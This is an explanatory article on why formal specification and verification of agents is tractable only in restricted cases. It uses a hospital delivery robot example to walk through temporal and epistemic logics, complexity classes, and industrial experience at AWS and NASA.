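# Why formal specification and verification of agents is tractable only in restricted cases

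## What does it mean to specify and verify an agent formally?

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as the control software of a delivery robot or an unmanned aircraft. Specifying an agent formally means stating in a mathematical language what it must do. A declarative specification uses a logic to state what must hold of the agent's behaviour, without saying how to achieve it. *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis's tutorial on trusting robots, defines verification as "proving or disproving the correctness of a system" against a formal specification. Disproof is often the more useful outcome, because it can come with a concrete run of the program that breaks the requirement.

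The usual alternative to formal verification is testing, which covers only the situations somebody thought to try. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018) start their survey, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, from the position that testing and simulation alone give too little evidence to certify an autonomous robot. A proof covers every run of the system it describes, but many logics rich enough to describe agents have no general reasoning algorithm, or only algorithms whose running time grows beyond what any computer can handle. People who verify agents in practice therefore work with restricted languages and finite, simplified models.

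### A delivery robot with twelve states

A small hospital robot, for example, might move between three rooms in a row. It collects parcels in the dock, crosses the corridor, and hands them over in the ward. At any moment, the robot may or may not be carrying a parcel, and a person may or may not be in the corridor. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the modeller chooses to include. Here, a state specifies which room the robot is in, whether it is carrying a parcel, and whether the person is in the corridor, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The person is part of the environment, which is everything that can change the state but that the agent doesn't control.

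A transition system is a set of states together with the possible steps between them. The lecture course *Model Checking* (Katoen, 2019) gives the standard definition as a tuple (S, Act, →, I, AP, L). For the robot, S is the set of 12 states, and I contains the single initial state, in which the robot is empty in the dock and the corridor is clear. The actions in Act are wait, move to a neighbouring room, load a parcel (only in the dock, when empty) and unload it (only in the ward, when loaded). AP is the set of basic yes-or-no facts *dock*, *corridor*, *ward*, *loaded* and *person*, and L labels each state with the facts that are true in it. The arrow stands for the steps. In each step the robot performs one action, while the corridor may become occupied, become clear or stay as it was. There are 64 transitions in total.

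Nothing in this model determines when the person comes or goes. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and *Transition systems* (Tripakis, 2019) lists it as a crucial feature because it spares the modeller from having to model everything. Here the modeller can leave out the hospital's staff rota, the visiting hours and the state of the lifts, and specify only that either thing may happen next.

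A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the transitions. The requirement that runs be infinite goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977), which introduced temporal logic to program verification. Earlier work on correctness had mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute an answer and stop. Pnueli pointed out that halting is abnormal for an operating system, and that its correctness depends on how it responds to requests for as long as it runs. Agents are programs of this kind too. Pnueli defined a system as a set of states with a transition relation and an initial state, which was deliberately broad enough to include programs that drive robots.

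### Two requirements in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for describing single runs. Its formulas combine basic facts with the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and with four operators for time:

- X p, "next": p holds at the following moment.
- F p, "eventually": p holds now or at some later moment.
- G p, "always": p holds now and at every later moment.
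- p U q, "until": q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that one.

F and G can both be defined using U. F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F¬p, because p always holds exactly when it never fails. Lamport gives an example in a note on *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*. In Pnueli's logic, denying that it always rains means asserting that it eventually stops.

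A transition system satisfies an LTL formula when all of its runs do. The hospital has two requirements for its robot. It must never enter the corridor while a person is there, and it must eventually deliver every parcel it picks up. In LTL they become:

Corridor rule: G((person ∧ ¬corridor) → X ¬corridor)

Delivery rule: G(loaded → F(ward ∧ ¬loaded))

Read aloud, the corridor rule is "always, if a person is in the corridor and the robot is outside it, then at the next moment the robot is still outside it". The delivery rule is "always, if the robot is loaded, then eventually it is in the ward and no longer loaded". Both translations involve decisions that the English sentences leave open. A shorter version of the corridor rule, G ¬(corridor ∧ person), would forbid the robot and a person ever to be in the corridor together. No robot that uses the corridor can guarantee this, since somebody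 may walk in while it is there. The longer formula restricts only what the robot does next when a person is already in the corridor. The delivery rule would be satisfied even if the robot dropped its parcel in the corridor and later entered the ward empty. That cannot happen in this model, because the robot can unload only in the ward. In a model that lets it unload elsewhere, the formula G(loaded → (loaded U (ward ∧ ¬loaded))) would rule this out.

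Three runs show the rules at work. "Clear" means that nobody is in the corridor.

| Moment | Patient run | Hasty run | Blocked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dock, empty, clear | dock, empty, clear | dock, empty, clear |
| 2 | dock, loaded, person | dock, loaded, person | dock, loaded, person |
| 3 | dock, loaded, person | corridor, loaded, person | dock, loaded, person |
| 4 | dock, loaded, clear | ward, loaded, clear | dock, loaded, person |
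| 5 | corridor, loaded, clear | ward, empty, clear | dock, loaded, person |
| 6 | ward, loaded, clear | ward, empty, clear | dock, loaded, person |
| 7 and for ever after | ward, empty, clear | ward, empty, clear | dock, loaded, person |
| Corridor rule | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| Delivery rule | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

An observer can tell at moment 3 that the hasty run has violated its requirement, because nothing that happens later can undo the violation, but can never be sure the blocked run has failed, because at every moment the person might still leave and the robot might still deliver. Pnueli divided requirements in much the same way, into invariance, where a property holds throughout, and eventuality, where one situation is guaranteed to follow another at some point.

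Pnueli's method restricted the specification language from the beginning. A language with explicit variables for points in time can express any dependence on time, but Pnueli preferred to "limit the expressive power of the language" and see how much reference to time useful properties need. Invariance needs one time variable and eventuality needs two, while a rule that two users get a resource in the order they requested it seems to need four.

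### Knowledge, belief and intention

Both rules so far concern what happens, but many requirements on agents also concern what the agent can tell about what happens. Suppose the robot can see into the corridor through the dock's glass door but not through the ward's solid one. When the robot is in the ward and empty, its sensors give the same readings whether or not somebody is in the corridor.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) turns this into a definition. An agent knows a fact at a given point exactly when the fact holds at every point the agent cannot distinguish from that one. With K for "the robot knows that", K ¬person is true in the dock whenever the corridor is clear. In the ward it is false even when the corridor is clear, because one of the two states the robot cannot tell apart contains a person. K ward is true there, since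 both are ward states. The points an agent can distinguish depend on its memory as well as its sensors. Halpern and Moses let an agent's view be any function of its history, so an agent that stores all its past observations can distinguish more points than one that has only its current readings.

The knowledge operator K combines freely with temporal operators. For example, G((¬corridor ∧ X corridor) → K ¬person) requires the robot to enter the corridor only when it knows that nobody is there. With the solid door in place, a robot that obeys this formula will never leave the ward again. The plain corridor rule has the same result for a different reason, because the robot must act the same way in two states it cannot tell apart, and the rule forbids entering in one of them. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express what a group of agents can bring about, whatever the other agents do.

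Belief works like knowledge, except that beliefs can be false. In *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), Singh, Rao and Georgeff assign to each agent at each moment a set of moments that it regards as possible, and the agent believes whatever is true at all of them. Knowledge requires the set to include the actual moment, but belief does not. For example, a robot whose camera has frozen on an old image of an empty corridor believes that the corridor is clear even when a person is standing in it. Under the standard conditions on the set, if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it, and if it does not believe something, it believes that it does not. Singh and colleagues regard the latter as a particularly strong assumption for an agent with limited resources.

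The definition itself also makes a cruder idealisation, that an agent knows everything that follows logically from its knowledge, however long the derivation. This is because those consequences are true in all the same states. Logicians call the problem logical omniscience, and no real agent is omniscient in this way. The harm depends on who uses the logic. Singh and colleagues distinguish languages that an agent reasons in from languages that a designer uses to reason about the agent. A designer who writes K ¬person is describing which information reaches the robot, and need not suppose that the robot computes anything with it.

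The belief-desire-intention (BDI) account extends this vocabulary to what an agent wants and what it has decided to do. In the version of Singh and colleagues, desires are represented by a set of moments the agent would like to reach, and intentions by a set of selected paths into the future. The agent intends p when p comes true at some point on every selected path. The delivery robot may believe that the corridor is clear, desire both to deliver its parcel and to recharge its battery, and intend the delivery. Intending the delivery does not guarantee it, since in the blocked run the robot can keep its intention forever without fulfilling it. BDI is also the name of a family of programming languages in which beliefs, goals and plans are explicit data. Fisher and Dennis describe an aircraft controller built this way, with beliefs such as "waiting at runway", desires such as avoiding near-misses,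 and intentions such as taxiing to the runway and holding position there. Because the program stores these attitudes explicitly, a verifier can check formulas about them against the program itself.

### Satisfiability, model checking and synthesis

A designer can ask three different questions about a specification. They look alike, and much of the confusion about how hard verification is comes from treating them as the same question.

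A formula is satisfiable if some model makes it true. Checking satisfiability also settles what a specification implies, because a conclusion follows exactly when no model satisfies both the specification and the negation of the conclusion. For example, the delivery rule implies G(loaded → F ward), since no run that satisfies the rule contains a loaded robot that never reaches the ward. The two rules together do not imply F loaded, which says that the robot eventually picks something up, because a robot that stays empty in the dock forever satisfies both.

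Suppose the hospital adds that the robot must at some point load a parcel and that the corridor is always occupied. Suppose the specification also includes formulas saying that the robot starts in the dock and can get from there to the ward only through the corridor. The combined specification is unsatisfiable, because the corridor rule keeps the robot in the dock forever and the delivery rule requires it to reach the ward. The facts about the floor plan have to be included as formulas because a satisfiability test covers all possible models, including hospitals where the dock opens directly onto the ward.

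Model checking determines whether a given model satisfies a formula, so it needs a definite program. Suppose the ward door is glass again, and a cautious program loads the robot whenever it is empty in the dock and unloads it whenever it is loaded in the ward. When the robot is loaded in the dock or empty in the ward, the program sends it into the corridor if the corridor is clear and makes it wait otherwise. From the corridor, the robot goes on to the ward if loaded and back to the dock if empty. Each state now has one action instead of several, and 24 of the 64 transitions remain.

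The cautious program obeys the corridor rule because the corridor is clear in the only two situations that lead into it. This argument is a small instance of induction, which Pnueli gives as the universal method for invariance. A property that is true at the start and preserved by every possible step is true throughout. For eventualities, Pnueli describes a method that uses a number that falls with each step until the goal is reached. The natural candidate is the number of steps left before delivery, which is three in the dock, two in the corridor and one in the ward. It falls everywhere except in the state "dock, loaded, person", where the robot waits and the count stays at three. If the person never leaves, the result is the blocked run, which a model checker would return as a counterexample.

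One repair is to make an assumption about the environment explicit. G F ¬person means that the corridor is clear infinitely often. The cautious program satisfies the weaker requirement (G F ¬person) → (delivery rule), since the robot will eventually find the corridor clear and the count will then run down to zero. Calculations on the model cannot establish whether visitors and trolleys in a real hospital satisfy the assumption.

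Fisher and Dennis distinguish several ways to check a system against a requirement. In proof, formulas describe both the system and the requirement, and the verifier derives the requirement from the system's description. Model checking in the strict sense explores all paths through a finite model of the system. Program model checking explores the executions of the actual code rather than a separate model. Runtime verification checks only the execution in progress.

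Synthesis is the problem of deciding whether a program can be guaranteed to satisfy the specification and, if so, building it. A program that never loads anything satisfies the two hospital rules, though this is a disappointing solution. If F loaded is added as a requirement, no program can guarantee all three, because a person may step into the corridor just as the robot loads its parcel and stay there forever, forcing the robot to break one of the two rules. The three requirements are still satisfiable, since the patient run meets them all. Satisfiability allows the person's movements to be chosen to suit the specification, whereas a synthesised program has to succeed whatever the person does. If the delivery rule is again made conditional on G F ¬person, the cautious program is a solution.

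### The ladder of difficulty

For 12 states, pencil and paper are enough for all of this. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, n. It measures time in elementary steps and memory in storage cells, always for the worst input of size n, and sorts problems into classes by how fast these amounts grow. The table lists the classes in order, from the easiest problems to those that are infeasible to solve.

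| Class | Plain meaning | A problem at this level |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in time that grows polynomially, like n² or n³ | Whether the robot can get from the dock to the ward in a given transition system |
| NP | A "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time | Whether some choice of true and false makes a propositional formula true |
| PSPACE | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Satisfiability and model checking for LTL |
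| EXPTIME | Solvable in time 2 to the power of a polynomial | Whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board |
| 2EXPTIME | Solvable in time 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial | Satisfiability for CTL*, a temporal logic that can also refer to alternative futures |
| Nonelementary | No fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the time | Truth in certain logics that quantify over sets of moments |
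| Undecidable | No algorithm halts on every input with the right answer | Whether an arbitrary program ever halts |

Tractable means "in P", and decidable means "anywhere above the last row" of the table. Each class from P to 2EXPTIME contains the one before it, so membership in a class gives only an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. Theorists use reductions to establish a lower limit. A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another, in polynomial time and with the same answer. A problem is hard for a class when every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete when it also belongs to the class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives these definitions, and also gives checking a set of specifications for consistency as a typical use of the NP problem in the table. Demri and Schnoebelen (2002), in *The Complexity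 of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, cite it as well known that satisfiability and model checking for LTL are both PSPACE-complete. Two of the robot's questions therefore have the same complexity by this measure, although answering them is very different in practice.

Theorists have proved that EXPTIME contains problems outside P, but not that NP does. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a blog post of 24 November, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P and NP differ at 96 percent. Aaronson had lowered the estimate from 97 to 95 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture under which satisfiability of propositional formulas would take exponential time, then raised it to 96 when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Calling a problem "NP-complete" therefore means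 that nobody has a polynomial algorithm for it and that such an algorithm would yield one for every problem in NP, not that the problem provably takes exponential time.

At n = 50, n² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is about a million billion. A double exponential passes four billion at n = 5. *The Power of Non-Determinism in Higher-Order Implicit Complexity* (2017) sets out a hierarchy of complexity classes, with P at the bottom and one more exponential at each level, and defines "elementary" as the union of all the levels. A nonelementary problem lies outside that union, so the height of the tower of exponentials grows with the input. A tower of five twos is already a number of 19,729 digits. In *Complexity Hierarchies Beyond Elementary*, Schmitz (2013) finds that nonelementary problems arise naturally in logic and verification, some with complexity far beyond any such tower.

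Even these problems can be solved by an algorithm that eventually finishes, but some mathematical problems have no such algorithm, as Gödel, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*. The standard example is the halting problem, which applies directly to agents. If the delivery robot's control program has unlimited memory, it could run any computation and send the robot to the ward only once that computation finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a robot ever reaches the ward could also tell whether an arbitrary computation ever halts, so no such algorithm exists.

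## What is a declarative specification supposed to gain?

Since the late 1950s, researchers have offered several reasons to state in logic that a robot should reach the ward, even though no algorithm can decide in general whether it ever does. A declarative specification is supposed to let people instruct an agent without knowing its code, and to expose contradictions before anyone builds the agent. The same text might serve as specification, program and subject of a proof. It might also explain the agent's behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, and supply evidence for certification. Industrial experience supports the claim about finding errors early much better than it supports the other claims.

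### Instructions that do not depend on the code

The idea of instructing a machine in statements goes back to *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), which proposed a program called the advice taker. It would draw immediate conclusions from a list of premises in a formal language. Some conclusions would be statements and others commands, and the program would carry out the commands. McCarthy expected people to improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", with little or no knowledge of how it worked.

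McCarthy acknowledged that a list of commands runs faster, because the procedure is already laid out, and that it assumes nothing about what the machine knows. Declarative sentences, however, can build on what the machine already knows, and the machine can work out their consequences. Their meaning also depends much less on their order, so it is easy to add more later. A hospital manager who wants the delivery robot to stay out of the ward at mealtimes could add one sentence, whereas a programmer might have to find every place in the code that sends the robot there.

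The advice taker was only a proposal, so these advantages were predictions. Adding sentences later without studying the existing ones is also risky, because the new sentences may contradict them.

### A conflict between two reasonable rules

The hospital already has its corridor rule, under which the robot may not enter the corridor while a person is there. Suppose the fire officer now asks that a robot in the ward leave at the next step whenever the fire alarm is sounding, so that it does not get in the way of the beds. With *alarm* as a new basic fact, the new rule is:

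Alarm rule: G((alarm ∧ ward) → X ¬ward)

The two rules can conflict, though a reviewer who read them one after the other might well approve both. Suppose the robot is in the ward, the alarm is sounding and somebody is in the corridor, which is likely enough during a fire. The robot is outside the corridor, so the corridor rule requires ¬corridor at the next moment. The alarm rule requires ¬ward at the same moment. The ward's only door leads to the corridor, which gives the floor-plan formula G(ward → X(ward ∨ corridor)). The next moment must therefore also satisfy ward ∨ corridor, and no state satisfies all three conditions.

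A plain consistency check would miss this conflict, because the two rules and the floor plan can be satisfied together, for example by a run in which the alarm never sounds. To expose the conflict, the designer adds the situation as a formula, F(ward ∧ alarm ∧ person), and checks again. The specification is now unsatisfiable, but dropping either rule makes it satisfiable again, which shows that both rules contribute to the conflict. Synthesis is a stricter test. A program can guarantee both rules only by keeping the robot out of the ward for good, because the alarm might be sounding and the person present when the robot arrives.

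The fire officer could allow the alarm rule to be delayed until the corridor is clear, or the hospital could suspend the corridor rule during alarms. The hospital can't determine which is better by logic alone, but it can choose before paying for any software. Checking so few formulas by hand takes a minute, though checking a large specification can require more computation than is practical.

### Running the specification

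A specification precise enough to check may also be precise enough to run. *METATEM* (Fisher, 2006) describes a programming language built on this idea, in which executing a formula means constructing a model of it one state at a time. The formula is first put into a normal form with three types of rule, which state what holds at the start, what must hold next if certain facts hold now, and what must eventually hold. The interpreter works forward from the first state, keeps a list of unachieved goals, and returns to an earlier choice when it meets a contradiction.

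*Exploring the Future with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Fisher and Ghidini, 2008) traces the process for a car specified by eight rules. An attempt to start the engine either fails or succeeds, and the car must eventually move. A failed start is permanent and rules out moving. The interpreter tries failure first, but the car could then never move, so the interpreter backtracks and tries success. The car then broadcasts "here we go!" to other agents, and the interpreter can no longer backtrack past that point.

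Fisher reports a theorem that, for propositional rules, the interpreter generates a model if and only if the rules are satisfiable, provided it always attempts its oldest outstanding goals first. This links the program very closely to its specification, but it assumes that the interpreter is free to choose what happens. In the car example, it even chose whether the engine would start. A delivery robot cannot choose whether a corridor is empty or undo a step into an occupied one. Fisher also gives up the guarantee for rules in first-order logic, which can refer to all the objects of some type, and treats executing them as an attempt that may fail.

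Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2004), in *Logic-based specification languages for intelligent software agents*, surveyed six executable languages, including METATEM's multi-agent version. They argue that logic can be used to specify, program and verify agents, and that a developer who specifies an agent in an executable language gets a working prototype without extra work. They also found that most such languages ran slowly, scaled poorly and could not work with outside software, which made them suitable only for simple prototypes.

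### One language for the agent, another for its designer

The advice taker and METATEM both put logic inside the agent, which computes with formulas as it runs. In the fire-alarm example, only the designer reasons in logic, and the robot could run on any code. Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish these internal and external uses of logic in *Formal Methods in DAI*. They write that one language would ideally serve both, but they consider this infeasible in general. An agent in changing surroundings has to decide in time, so it needs an internal language it can compute with quickly. A designer has to describe the many complex behaviours of a system of autonomous agents, which takes a more expressive language and therefore more computation. The designer has time for this, since a proof can run over the weekend, while the robot at the dock door may have only a second to decide whether to go.

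METATEM uses a single language for both purposes, but its designer had to accept a weaker language to do so, which supports their view. Fisher, in *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework*, judged many of the logics that combine time with belief, desire and intention too complex for practical use, so that version of METATEM leaves out belief and represents goals as plain "eventually" formulas. Fisher and Ghidini include beliefs, but they limit how deeply an agent may nest beliefs about beliefs, and the agent treats any belief beyond the limit as false.

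### Reasons for acting and evidence for certification

The belief-desire-intention account also lets a designer define an agent's current state, and what it might do in different situations, without regard to its implementation, according to Singh and colleagues. Fisher adds that for an autonomous agent it is vital to describe why it acts as well as what it does. In one of Fisher and Ghidini's examples, an agent wants to be famous, sleep, eat lunch and make lunch. It has no plan for becoming famous, so it moves that goal to the end of its list. It moves eating lunch to the front, then puts making lunch ahead of it, because it must make lunch before it can eat it. A reader can see from the list why the agent is making lunch. This explanation is reliable only to the extent that the program matches the logic, and Singh and colleagues concede that most systems of their day had "only limited fidelity"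 to the theories they claimed to implement.

Certification is the most ambitious of the promised gains because a regulator has to be persuaded as well as the designer. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2025) describes an inspection rover whose developers tried to build proofs into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for use. They derived 28 requirements from a hazard analysis, formalised them all and verified them against models of the rover. Where the model checker could not handle a property, they used a theorem prover and a separate model of the rover's planner. The exercise shows how a proof can address a particular hazard, but the paper reports no regulator's verdict, so it remains unclear how much weight a regulator would give such a proof.

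### Amazon's experience

The fullest industrial evidence comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Its storage services have no explicit beliefs or goals, but like the robot they run indefinitely and must handle events they do not control, such as crashes and lost messages. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) is an account by engineers who used the specification language TLA+ on ten large systems there. They wrote both the properties a service must have and an abstract version of its design in TLA+, and a model checker tested the design against the properties.

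Their first big success was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The engineer responsible had already tested the code under simulated network failures and written informal proofs, which caught several bugs. The engineer then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, which exposed another bug that could lose data. The shortest run leading to it had 35 steps, and reviews and testing had missed it.

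Another engineer specified an algorithm with a known bug that several reviews had missed and that had surfaced only after months of testing. The engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. More impressively, since the engineer already knew about the bug, the model checker also showed that the fix the team had designed and reviewed did not work. On a different algorithm, two engineers wrote specifications in quite different styles and found the same bug, so the benefit did not depend on one person's way of writing.

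The Amazon cases are success stories reported by advocates of the method. Neither they nor the studies of requirements tools include a controlled comparison, in which similar teams build the same service with and without a specification. The Amazon cases do show that specification can find serious errors that competent people missed using other methods, but they don't show how often it does so or how much effort each error takes to find.

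A decade later, Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, reported the same main gains but more difficulty with training. The 2015 article had described engineers at every level getting useful results within two to three weeks. When AWS extended TLA+ beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled, apparently because it looks more like mathematics than code. Some early users had learned it in their evenings and weekends and were probably not typical. AWS moved towards P, a language in which engineers describe a design as state machines that send each other messages.

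Brooker and Desai also describe benefits that have little to do with bugs. Engineers who modelled a protocol for Aurora, another database, found a way to reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half without weakening its safety. Brooker and Desai think the most important use of a specification may be as a test oracle, which supplies the right answers for checking what the real system does. PObserve, a tool built in 2023, does this by comparing the logs of running services with their P specifications.

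These specifications do not capture some failures. When a slow server causes its clients to give up and retry, the retries add to the load and can make the service useless to customers without violating any logical property. In 2015 the engineers knew of no feasible way to predict this from a formal model, and AWS has since relied increasingly on simulation. The hospital's delivery rule has a similar gap, because a robot that delivers every parcel a year late satisfies it.

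### Requirements in structured English

AWS engineers mostly specify designs, while users of NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) work at an earlier stage, specifying requirements. They write in a restricted English with fixed places for the component, condition, timing and required response, as in "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic and draws a diagram of its meaning.

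Farrell and colleagues used FRET in four projects. For an aircraft engine controller, they began with 14 requirements from an industrial partner and ended with 42 after talking with the partner and studying the test cases. The increase indicates roughly how much the original English had left open, but not how many faults the exercise prevented. For a lung ventilator, they could express 121 of 142 requirements. FRET's language had no direct way to write "for every sensor", which they wanted in both the engine and the rover projects.

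The fourth project was a robotic arm for grasping spent rocket stages in orbit. Monitors based on the formal requirements revealed bugs in the requirements themselves, which shows that a precise requirement can still be wrong. One step of the arm's image processing later became a challenge at VerifyThis 2022, a verification competition, with five properties to prove. The best three teams scored two out of five. Some competitors specified further properties but could not verify them.

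A specification can be useful without any such proof. Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues applied formal methods to three spacecraft fault-protection systems while the requirements were still changing, and the project teams used the results to improve their informal documents.

### The practitioners' doubts

Some practitioners think formal methods don't help them, and Singh and colleagues grant that in many cases they may be right. Precision takes time, so a formal approach lags behind improvised construction, which often works in the short run. Choosing a formalism is also hard, because it has to express the problem and still be tractable. Even a good formalism works best when it is built into tools and used by specially trained designers.

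They reply that formal methods lead to a clearer understanding of problems and solutions in the long run, and that several techniques from agent research were already used in practical systems, usually as a key part rather than the whole. They say there is general agreement about the long-run benefit but offer no measurements. Amazon's experience partly answers the complaint about speed, since the DynamoDB engineer thought that writing and checking the TLA+ specifications had taken less time than the informal proofs. The practitioners had a point about training, since Brooker and Desai still list the steep learning curve and the need for specialist knowledge among the main barriers. Singh and colleagues recommend carefully engineered, tractable logics that "may not be expressive in general" but are powerful enough for a specific class of tasks.

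## Why is it so hard to work out what a specification implies?

To find out what the hospital's rules imply, a designer needs an algorithm for satisfiability. How much computation this takes depends on the language the rules are written in, and for some languages no such algorithm exists.

*A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) traces the difficulty to how much a language lets people leave out. It studies knowledge bases, which are collections of sentences that a program treats as true. Suppose the delivery robot has a list of parcels with a bed number for each. It can find how many are for bed 3 by counting. If somebody adds "parcel 7 is for bed 3 or bed 5", counting is no longer enough, and the robot has to consider both cases. Twenty independent sentences of this kind give about a million combinations. First-order logic, which adds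 "every" and "some", lets people leave out much more, such as how many parcels there are. No algorithm can always decide whether a sentence follows from a first-order knowledge base. Even without "every" and "some", the problem is co-NP-complete, so it is as hard as showing that no assignment of true and false satisfies a propositional formula.

Levesque and Brachman considered two easier remedies and rejected both. Faster theorem provers help on many questions but are not guaranteed to help on any given one. A time limit guarantees an answer, possibly "unknown", but then nobody can state in advance which questions the program will answer. This unpredictability matters little to a mathematician, who can wait months for a result, but a great deal to a robot that must determine whether it is raining before it can act, and that may stall on a minor but logically difficult subproblem. Levesque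 and Brachman instead recommended restricting the language, so that the program still works out exactly what its sentences imply.

The restrictions have to be chosen with care, because small changes in a language can greatly increase the computation needed for inference. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, called it "perilously sensitive" to such changes. In the small language they studied, inference has a polynomial algorithm, but it becomes intractable when the language adds a construct that narrows a relation such as "child" to "child who is a doctor".

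Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied that a language restricted in this way can no longer serve its intended purpose. They had worked extensively with NIKL, a system with a restricted language, and found many useful concepts that it could not define. Users had to enter those concepts as undefined names, about which the system could infer very little, or build their own extensions outside it. The extensions made inference intractable again, in a different way for each application. Doyle and Patil also objected to judging a language by its worst case. A construct that can make inference slow may do no harm if people use it sparingly, and a slow inference may be worthwhile if the answer is valuable enough. They preferred a fully expressive language, even if its reasoner sometimes fails to find an answer.

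Levesque and Brachman have the better argument for the robot at the dock door, since a late answer is useless there. A designer who checks a specification overnight can tolerate an occasional "unknown", so Doyle and Patil's reply is stronger in that case. But their remedy limits verification, because if an incomplete reasoner finds no contradiction between the corridor rule and the alarm rule, the designer still doesn't know whether there is one.

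### From propositional logic to first-order temporal logic

The table shows how the cost of satisfiability rises with the language.

| Language | A requirement it can express | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | The robot is not in the dock and the ward at once | NP-complete |
| LTL | Whenever the robot is loaded, it eventually delivers | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | Wherever the robot goes, it can still get back to the dock | EXPTIME-complete |
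| CTL* | There is a future in which the robot visits the ward again and again | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| First-order logic | Every parcel is for some bed | Undecidable, but a search through all proofs eventually finds any implication that holds |
| First-order temporal logic | Whenever a parcel arrives, the robot eventually delivers that parcel | Undecidable, and no proof system yields every implication that holds |

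In propositional logic, a satisfying choice of true and false is itself a short certificate. LTL has no such certificate in general, because a short formula can force a very long run. Suppose a designer uses 40 basic facts, b₀ to b₃₉, as the binary digits of a counter that goes up by one at every step. A digit should change exactly when all the lower digits are 1:

G((b₀ ∧ … ∧ bᵢ₋₁) ↔ (bᵢ ↔ X ¬bᵢ))

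The 40 formulas of this form fit on a page or two, but every run that satisfies them passes through 2⁴⁰ (over a trillion) states before repeating one. An algorithm still needs little memory, because it can guess the run one state at a time and store only the current state and a little extra information, such as which "eventually" requirements have not yet been met. This is why the problem is in PSPACE.

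CTL and CTL* can also refer to alternative futures, using A for "on every future" and E for "on some future". In CTL, each A or E must be followed directly by a path operator such as G or F. The table's CTL requirement is AG EF dock, which LTL cannot express because it concerns what the robot could do rather than what it does. With A and E, a formula can describe a game in which the robot must reply to every move by the environment. If each position is described by n facts, the number of positions can be exponential in n, and in the worst case an algorithm has to examine a large share of them. Satisfiability for CTL is EXPTIME-complete, so it is provably outside P.

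CTL* drops the rule about the order of operators, so a designer can write EGF ward, the table's example, or put any other LTL formula after an E. The standard algorithm then has to follow many futures that share a beginning. It does this with a deterministic automaton, which reads a run state by state and always has exactly one next move. For an LTL formula of length n, such an automaton may need a number of states doubly exponential in n.

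First-order logic is undecidable, as Church and Turing proved in 1936, but a program can list all possible proofs. The program eventually reaches a proof of any implication that holds, but it may run forever on one that doesn't. When the language can also express time, even this unlimited search fails.

### What an agent remembers

Requirements about what agents know add further difficulty. In 1989, Halpern and Vardi classified 96 logics of knowledge and time, from six choices of language and sixteen combinations of assumptions about the agents. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, by Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, summarises the results for the 48 that use linear time.

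Their assumptions are about what agents remember and find out. An agent has perfect recall if its state at each moment records everything it has observed. If its sensors have read l, l, l′, l, l, it remembers l, l′, l, because without a clock it cannot tell how long each reading lasted. No learning, the mirror image of perfect recall, means that an agent never rules out a run it now considers possible. In a synchronous system, all agents can read a common clock. In a system with a unique initial state, every run starts from the same situation. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

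The table gives the main results. EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, lies between EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME.

| Assumptions | One agent | Several agents | Several agents, with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about memory or learning | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Perfect recall | Double-exponential time | Nonelementary | Π¹₁ |
| No learning | EXPSPACE | Nonelementary | Π¹₁ |
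| No learning, synchronous, unique initial state | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |

Π¹₁ is a level of undecidability far above the halting problem. For a logic at this level, no list of axioms and rules generates exactly the valid formulas.

Adding knowledge to LTL doesn't make it harder to work out what a specification implies if the agents have no special memory, even if there are several of them. Perfect recall does make it harder, as the 12-state hospital shows. A robot's knowledge depends only on its current sensor readings if it has no memory, but with perfect recall it depends on the set of states that fit everything the robot has seen, and 12 states have 4,095 non-empty subsets. If a second robot also has perfect recall, and a requirement concerns what it knows about the first robot's knowledge, we have to consider sets of those subsets, and there are about 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ of these.

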